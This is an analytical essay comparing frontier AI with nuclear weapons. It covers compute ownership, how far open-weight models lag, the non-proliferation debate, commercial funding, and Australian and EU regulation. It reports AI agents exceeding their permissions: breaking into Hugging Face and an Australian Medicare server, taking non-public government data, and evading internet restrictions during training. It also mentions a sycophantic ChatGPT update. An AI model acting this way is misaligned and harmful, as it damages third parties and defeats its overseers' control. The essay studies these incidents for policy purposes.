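| Google alone | About 25% | Chips owned at the end of 2025 |
| All Chinese companies | Just over 5% | Chips owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones |
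| OpenAI | 10–15% | Chips in use at the end of 2025, mostly rented |

Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between the two Chinese figures. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That would make the total roughly two million, a tenth of the world's. Some of the smuggled chips may have come through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

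Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not cover data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad. American rules generally allowed such rentals at the time of the estimate. The US Commerce Department has since tightened those rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

By Epoch AI's count, the five American companies' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities held a shrinking share of the largest machines. Private companies therefore own most of the computing power, the most important physical input to frontier AI, whereas governments built and owned the plants that made material for the first bombs.

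OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, which is also one of its main rivals. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and much else.

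### Who can stop a model?

Company executives make most of the decisions about what to train and release. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks. In September an agent got round the internet restrictions in a training run, and OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

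OpenAI then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic and Google had released new flagship models the week before. Unlike a president, who can prevent a nuclear launch by deciding against it, a developer that holds back a model may only give its rivals time to get ahead.

In its published safety policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this promise in the February 2026 version and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This makes commercial sense, but it weakens the commitment most when competitors are close behind.

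On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. The American government has stronger powers, and had already made limits on hacking ability a condition of release for some models. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that the executive branch could act alone by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry.

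Chinese companies make such decisions too. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model while it finished safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.)

None of these decisions is quite like launch authority. A launch order leads directly to explosions, often within the hour, and in most nuclear-armed states it is fairly clear who can give one. At an AI company, different people may decide to start a training run, connect a model to the internet, sell access to it or publish its weights. Any of these decisions can contribute to harm, but the harm usually also depends on what a user or the model itself does next. Harm can even happen when nobody has decided to release anything, as at Hugging Face.

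Publishing a model's weights comes closest to a nuclear launch, because it cannot be undone. A company can monitor a closed model, block a user or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once people have downloaded the weights, and that users can often remove the model's safeguards.

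### How long a lead lasts

The few companies with the best closed models do not keep any particular ability to themselves for long. Researchers measure the delay by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as a new open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

| What was compared | Delay |
|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyber tasks, AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
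| Cyber tasks, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| First American and first Soviet nuclear tests | 4 years |
| First nuclear tests by the United States and North Korea, the ninth of today's holders | 61 years |

When progress is fast, open-weight models can be only four months behind the best closed models and still be much less capable. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, about the same as an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's best model had reached 60 by that June (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

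In AISI's test, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is weak evidence of how either model would do against a well-run company.

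AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up on cyber tasks. But neither model it tested had to match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The six-to-seven-month delay in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is for a newer model, GLM-5.3, and suggests the gap may have widened again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American test found another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also well behind the leading American models at attacking software.

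Public tests may also understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, though it acknowledges that some private testers may have used inferior copies of the open models. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's latest model just 93 days behind on 3 December. A delay of three to nine months would cover most of these results.

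The comparison with nuclear weapons understates how quickly AI capabilities spread. There were still only two nuclear states after the Soviet Union caught up with the United States, but when an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, anyone with suitable hardware can have it the same day.

### Theft, imitation and cheaper training

An ability can spread even if its developer publishes nothing, most directly when someone steals the model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. After Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union drawings of the bomb, it still had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it took to train. In AISI's test, a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed models, at advertised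 prices. The estimated cost was $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model.

A developer can imitate a rival's model without stealing it, by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese developers have relied heavily on distillation, although several of those developers deny it. A closed developer can make imitation harder by looking for suspicious customers and hiding the reasoning steps that lead to an answer. Tom's Hardware reported in November that such defences, together with tighter controls on chips, might push Chinese models up to nine months behind, but Raschka's figure from a few weeks later shows no sign of that yet.

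The computing needed to train a capable model also keeps falling. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, with less than a third of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier, yet Kimi scored 22 points higher. Better methods explain some of this, though the estimate would not include anything a model gained by imitating others. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

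### The dispute over non-proliferation

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a non-proliferation policy for AI. They want to keep terrorists and other malicious users from getting models that could help them cause a catastrophe. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect their models' weights from theft, and safeguards would make models less likely to help with an attack.

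The case for keeping frontier AI in few hands rests on how much damage one attack could do. If a model could help a small group release a new disease, and someone would try it, a single failure to stop them might kill millions of people. Defences against such an attack do not yet exist, and controlling a few companies looks easier than preparing every hospital and power station.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of this, but argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that nonproliferation would still fail because the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls so fast. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, at a lower level of enrichment. Inspectors could at first watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary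 soil contains traces of uranium.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also expect non-proliferation to fail, describe what enforcing it might involve. Governments would have to license new models, restrict open-weight releases and limit access even to closed models. They might also have to control where researchers could work. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares this with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it treated as a weapon for export purposes. The government began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The restrictions mostly collapsed, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

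Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese firms could eventually catch up.

So far China has not caught up in chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Some chips get through despite export controls, but the controls seem to have limited how much AI training China can do. They are much less effective at stopping someone from running a small model that is already public.

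Toner calls the delay between closed and open-weight models an "adaptation buffer" and would use it to prepare. Once a closed model has a new ability, governments could strengthen defences much as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, and also stockpile protective equipment, before open-weight models gain the same ability. She supports modest measures to lengthen the delay, such as keeping the most capable models closed for a while, but not trying to make it permanent.

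This seems the better policy for misuse, but a buffer of three to nine months is very short. A software company can repair a flaw in that time, but a hospital may need years to replace old equipment. Even a prompt repair can come too late. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

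The critics are right that non-proliferation can't keep a dangerous AI ability in few hands for decades, as it has done with the atomic bomb. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's measures could be worth having if they delayed the spread by a few months and governments used that time to prepare. Toner herself admits that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive together.

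### What may stay with a few

Toner distinguishes controls on a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, from controls on the leading edge, which is whatever the best models can do at the time. A fixed capability is expensive to develop at first but soon becomes cheap. The leading edge moves forward as older abilities spread, so the same few companies can hold it for years, even if everyone else is only months behind.

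Computing power may make the leading edge more exclusive. Epoch AI offers a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Theirs grows fourfold each year, while the world's total only triples. After *t* years their share is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

which is about 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. Epoch calls this naive, and it cannot continue for long, because the two companies would run out of other people's chips to rent and would depend on how fast the world could make new ones. Chip production is already holding back new data centres, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, and new factories take years to build.

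But if developers find a way to make large advances with much less computing power, the companies with the most chips will lose much of their advantage. AI Frontiers cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who fears that simply using more computing power may stop producing rapid breakthroughs. The leading companies also need enough revenue or investment to keep buying or renting chips.

While frontier AI stays with a few developers and governments, so do the dangers that first appear there. A model that escapes during testing is the clearest case, since only its developer has it at that stage. Toner says her argument against non-proliferation does not apply to the risk of losing control of AI, and she thinks export controls are more realistic when the aim is to limit who can train frontier models. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to hide, though officials have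 little hope of finding eight chips in a basement.

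## Does commercial use of AI pay for frontier risk in a way civilian nuclear power did not?

A growing share of the money that frontier developers spend on chips comes from ordinary customers, while taxpayers have paid for nearly every nuclear weapon, mostly through military budgets. A team led by Stephen Schwartz at the Brookings Institution estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996. ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024.

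Military work contributed more to civilian nuclear power than civilian power contributed to weapons. The US Navy's submarine programme produced the pressurised water reactor, now the most common type in power stations. The first large American power reactor, which started at Shippingport in Pennsylvania in 1957, followed a design meant for an aircraft carrier. By then governments had paid for the basic research and the enrichment plants.

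### Electricity customers and the bomb

Selling nuclear electricity has sometimes helped pay for weapons. Calder Hall, which opened in north-west England in 1956, made plutonium for bombs and sold electricity to the grid. Its four reactors supplied a little under 200 megawatts of electricity, less than a fifth of what one large modern reactor supplies. Judging by their heat output, they could also make roughly 150 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for perhaps 15 to 30 bombs. The electricity sales made the British arsenal cheaper, but the government wanted the plutonium anyway and had already built plutonium reactors next door at Windscale that generated no electricity.

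In Russia, civilian customers kept plutonium production going after the armed forces had no more use for it. The last three plutonium production reactors, in two closed Siberian cities, also heated people's homes. Russia said it stopped using their new plutonium in weapons in 1994, but it kept some of the reactors running until 2008 and the rest until 2010 because the cities had no other adequate source of heat. For much of that time, the reactors made more than a tonne of plutonium a year.

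The Watts Bar power station's production of tritium for American warheads is a smaller matter. The warheads need regular top-ups because about 5.5 per cent of their tritium decays each year. Operators put rods containing lithium into the reactor, where neutrons turn some of the lithium into tritium. The programme costs the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year, out of a warhead budget of roughly $20 billion. The weapons budget pays the power station for the service, so electricity customers do not subsidise the warheads.

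Phil Johnstone and Andy Stirling, of the University of Sussex, argue that Britain keeps building expensive nuclear power stations partly because its navy needs nuclear engineers and suppliers for its submarines, including the ones that carry its missiles. On their account, electricity customers provide a less visible subsidy by helping to support an industry that the defence budget would otherwise have to support alone. Rolls-Royce, which makes the submarines' reactors, argued in 2017 that a civilian programme of small reactors would relieve the defence ministry of part of the burden of maintaining skills.

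Nobody has a good estimate of the size of this subsidy. In 2017 the National Audit Office expected customers to pay about £30 billion above market prices for electricity from one new station, Hinkley Point C. Most of that money pays for the station itself, and only the value of the shared skills would count as help for the navy. Britain began no new power reactors between 1988 and 2018 and still built submarines, though some were years late. Johnstone and Stirling are probably right that civilian work makes a nuclear navy cheaper to maintain, but it does not seem to decide whether Britain has one.

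### From today's customers to the next model

People who pay for a leading AI service are often paying to use a frontier model, whereas buying electricity from a nuclear power station doesn't give the customer use of a bomb. As AI Frontiers points out, companies have to make their models widely available to profit from them.

Money from these customers helps pay for the next model, and sales also persuade investors and lenders to put in more. The developer spends much of the total on computing power and uses a large part of that power to develop a better model, which brings in more customers.

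Anthropic and OpenAI are the best companies for following this chain because they have no older business to pay for their research. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's results from its IPO prospectus. *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) reports OpenAI's figures from investor documents. Both sets of figures are unaudited. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* gives Anthropic's computing costs.

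| July to September 2026 (unaudited) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion, adjusted |
| Share of operating costs covered by revenue | 97% | About 48% |
| Computing costs | $9.9 billion | Not published |

OpenAI's loss is an adjusted figure that may leave out some costs, such as pay in shares. Anthropic made a profit of 15 per cent of revenue by its own adjusted measure. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. The gap between their revenues is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

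OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's latest spending rate at close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Together the two companies are spending nearly as much on computing as the nine nuclear-armed states spend on their arsenals.

Only part of this computing power is used to answer customers' requests. Epoch AI has estimated how three developers divided their computing budgets in 2025, though its figures for Anthropic rest on press reports and are speculative. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates a newer split from Anthropic's prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* provides the nearest equivalent for OpenAI, a list of its payments to Microsoft, its main supplier.

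| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | $10.6 billion | $6.1 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion, including internal use | $2.4 billion | At least 71% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
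| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic figures for 2026 leave out up to $640 million for free users of Claude. With that amount included, research, training and internal use still took at least 66 per cent of the company's computing budget.

The training run that produces a finished model uses a small part of an AI company's research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that such runs took about 10 per cent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Customers therefore help pay for a lot of work on models they will never use, and some of the dangers of frontier AI, such as the break-ins during tests in July 2026, arise during that work.

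In the short run, customers can also take computing power away from research. Anthropic's prospectus says demand for its models exceeds its computing power, and the company runs all its work on one shared pool of chips. Heavy customer use in a given month may leave fewer chips for experiments, even if the revenue pays for more chips later.

### How much depends on future customers?

Anthropic's latest quarter, multiplied by four, gives a rough comparison between a developer's yearly revenue and its computing bill:

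Revenue: 4 × $17.0 billion ≈ $68 billion

Computing: 4 × $9.9 billion ≈ $40 billion

Other operating costs: 4 × $7.6 billion ≈ $30 billion

At this pace, Anthropic would lose about $2 billion a year. If it still divides its computing as it did in the first half of the year, at most $11 billion of the $40 billion it spends on computing serves paying customers, and at least $26 billion goes to research, training and internal use. Customers are therefore now paying for almost all of its research. They were not in the first half of 2025, when computing alone cost twice Anthropic's revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

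Anthropic's present revenue would not pay for what it has already ordered, so its expansion depends on customers it does not yet have. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that the company has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion falls due in the year from September 2026, and about $448 billion by the end of 2030. The $448 billion averages about $105 billion a year, or one and a half times Anthropic's present yearly revenue, before salaries.

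Lenders have already committed money in the expectation of those future customers. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided or promised for the project. The largest part, $34.5 billion, is for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which benefits when Anthropic uses more of these chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the protected lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest, while the unprotected ones, who are also repaid last, required 8.5 per cent.

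OpenAI depends on investors even more. Its losses grew nearly eightfold in 2025 and its spending reached $34 billion, according to leaked audited accounts (Where's Your Ed At, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). Research and development alone cost $19.2 billion that year, more than the company's revenue of about $13 billion, according to TechSpot. Forecasts of its revenue have also been unreliable. In October 2026, OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

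Some of the investment comes from companies that also sell computing power to the developers. Amazon and Google, for example, own shares in Anthropic and resell its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, $17.2 billion in 2025, which was more than OpenAI's revenue. Such investors may keep funding a developer for a while even if its prospects look poor, because part of the money comes back to them as sales.

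### What users give besides money

Users can also supply training data. In a 2022 experiment, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected requests that customers had sent to the company's models. Paid contractors wrote good answers to some requests and ranked the models' answers to others, and the team retrained GPT-3 on these answers and rankings. People preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. OpenAI learned from customers what people wanted to ask, but the contractors supplied most of the judgement about what a good answer was.

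More feedback from users does not always improve a model. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Much of the revenue also comes from business customers, whose contracts usually keep their data out of training by default.

User data also seems less important for potentially dangerous abilities. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Its score on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from about 16 to 71 per cent without user ratings. Developers can train a model to find software flaws in much the same way, since a program can check whether an attack worked.

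Selling access to a model can also help competitors. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A power company's customers cannot copy its reactor by using its electricity.

Customers and workers can also depend on a developer, which makes it harder for a government to stop the work. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). More than 11,900 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. Many employees own shares, and since November 2026 anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic shares.

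But a customer who relies on today's model may not want a more powerful one. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users complained that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. A company could pause training without interrupting anyone's service. Anthropic has more demand than it can meet, so a pause could raise its revenue at first by freeing chips to serve customers. Its investors would mainly worry that competitors would use the time to overtake it.

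Nuclear weapons have no customers, but they do have supporters with something to lose. American senators from states with missile bases have defended land-based missiles for decades, partly because of the jobs. Many more people would lose something if AI were shut down, and many of them are ordinary users who would notice the same day.

### What if adoption stalled?

The claim that commercial use pays for frontier risk is strongest if frontier work would shrink without commercial use. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stopped growing at about $68 billion a year. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from its share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If its other costs stayed the same and it paid for all the computing it has ordered, that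 money would last a little over three years. Anthropic could make it last longer by cancelling some contracts, though most of the large ones allow this only in narrow circumstances. It could also keep its research at roughly the present level if it found a way out of the planned expansion.

OpenAI would be in trouble sooner, because its revenue covers only about half its costs. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was completing another funding round in November, but investors would probably not keep funding it if it stopped attracting new customers. Sacra cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash from 2026 to 2030 than it would bring in.

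Some developers can pay for AI development without AI customers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and funded years of loss-making research with money from advertising. Meta lost more than $70 billion on virtual reality and related products between 2020 and 2025, although few people used them. Both companies could pay for frontier models in the same way, but spending is now much larger. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to overtake the cash from their operations. These five companies could fund a smaller programme from their existing profits, but not several more years of rapid growth.

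Investors have funded Chinese AI developers that have little revenue. Z.ai earned $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spent $312 million. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet some of their models are only months behind. They are this close partly because of the American companies' spending, since it is cheaper to follow methods that others have already shown to work.

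Governments could also take over funding frontier AI. The roughly $90 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on computing is about a tenth of the American defence budget. The United States has funded projects that were larger relative to its budget and had no customers. NASA took more than 4 per cent of federal spending in 1966, during the race to the Moon. So far, military customers have paid AI developers far less. The Pentagon's contracts with four American developers in July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each.

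Whether governments would pay depends on why adoption had stalled. If models were too unreliable for most work, militaries would probably lose interest too. If hospitals and banks were just slow to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a model could still be very useful for hacking, and a government might want it more because its rivals did.

Frontier work would therefore probably continue through a commercial stall, but with fewer developers and much slower growth in computing power. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and neither profits from older businesses nor any defence budget so far could sustain that for long. Commerce is probably the main reason the most capable models are improving this quickly, though it does not create the whole risk. Closing every nuclear power station in 1960 would not have slowed the arms race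 to a comparable degree.

### When buyers want safety

Customers can also make a seller more careful. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. He has an interest in saying so, but a bank has good reason to avoid a model that deletes its files or leaks its customers' data.

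Insurers also press companies for safety, a pressure that governments do not face over their warheads. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude claims related to AI from ordinary business policies. A company that cannot insure against an AI system's mistakes may ask for better evidence that the system is safe, or buy less of it. Insurance has also given nuclear power companies a reason to improve safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up an institute that inspects and grades their power stations, and a poor grade can raise a station's insurance premiums.

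Selling shares to the public also requires a company to disclose more than outsiders usually learn about a nuclear arsenal. Anthropic had to publish its computing costs and warn investors about its own technology. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, which says the company may "imminently" reach a point where AI is dramatically speeding up progress, as its safety policy defines it. The earlier version disclosed that the company had delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns.

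These pressures work best when the buyer is also the one who might be hurt. A hospital that buys a faulty model can stop paying for it, but Hugging Face was not a customer in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. Buyers may also prefer a cheaper or more capable model to a safer one if the danger falls mostly on other people.

Courts can help such outsiders. Advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The lawsuit may be difficult to win before such harm has happened, and afterwards a company can pay only what it has. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it judges safety rules. At that rate, Anthropic's entire market value of about $2 trillion would cover only some 150,000 deaths,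 and the shares would be worth far less by the time anyone tried to collect.

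## What say do countries without frontier developers have?

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the breach, based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament in November.

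The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, read some internal files and settings, and left a small test file there. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later, it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models.

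The prime minister's office heard about the break-in 92 days after it happened.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Reason for the delay | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to about 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not noticed the break-in | Better monitoring of tests and training |
| About 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | A legal duty to report |
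| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The news moved slowly through the government | A proper contact point for such reports |

OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. It then emailed an address for public security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for their minister said it had no regulatory implications. Less than eight weeks later, the government announced a new law.

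### What Australia could compel

Australia could take its own portal offline and search its records, but it had very little power over OpenAI. No law required the company to report the break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament in October that they would welcome such a law and acknowledged that for now they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

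Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at a parliamentary committee hearing in Sydney on 6 October and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An Australian committee has no practical way to force a witness in California to attend. Kwon apologised and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email.

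The hearing did bring out some new information. In September, ministers had said OpenAI's agents might have visited three other government websites, and that these visits seemed entirely normal (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had taken data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state sites. It had also warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

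Prosecuting OpenAI would have been difficult. Australian law forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, but a prosecutor has to prove intention or knowledge. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent can have neither because it has no legal personality. The prosecutor would have to prove intention or knowledge on the company's part, which is very hard if nobody there had foreseen what the agent did. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This is an odd reason, since the prime minister had announced the break-in to the world's press.

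Embarrassment may have changed OpenAI's behaviour more than the law did. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during training, and that this had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

### The law Australia is planning

A week after the hearing, the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

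On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review and announced a new AI safety regulator. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers that want to operate in Australia would have to maintain security at every stage of development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027 but has not yet said which companies it would cover or when it would take effect.

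The review also asked officials to consider a crime of "failure to prevent", for a company that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. This would avoid the problem that Hattie describes, because a prosecutor would not have to prove what the company intended. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the Medicare break-in would have been illegal under the new rules (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)).

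A duty to report would have dealt with only 29 of the 92 days. The duty to maintain security during development could have dealt with the other 54 days before OpenAI's email, and perhaps prevented the break-in. But a regulator in Canberra would find it hard to check what happens during a test in San Francisco. The law would also depend on companies wanting to do business in Australia, but an agent can break into an Australian website even if its developer has no customers there.

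Australia has plenty of the land and renewable energy that developers want for data centres. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) mentions that OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney. But the government also wants the investment, so it may be reluctant to threaten to turn it away.

### Europe's powers over models on sale

The European Union (EU) is a much larger market, with about 450 million people, and its AI Act is already in force. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

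Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a company to restrict the sale of a model, or to withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

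There is very little evidence yet of how the Commission will use these powers. A fine in the first few months was unlikely, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

Even the largest possible fine might not deter a fast-growing company. For OpenAI, it would be roughly $390 million, or 3 per cent of 2025 revenue. By its own adjusted figure, the company lost that much every three or four days in the third quarter of 2026.

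Losing access to the market would hurt developers more. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Four weeks later OpenAI restored the service with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. But companies can also threaten to withhold their products. In 2024 Meta kept some of its new models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

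The AI Act is weakest where the Medicare case was most worrying, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Once a company sells a high-risk model in Europe, it must also address the risks from that model's development. But OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and such a model is probably outside the Act altogether.

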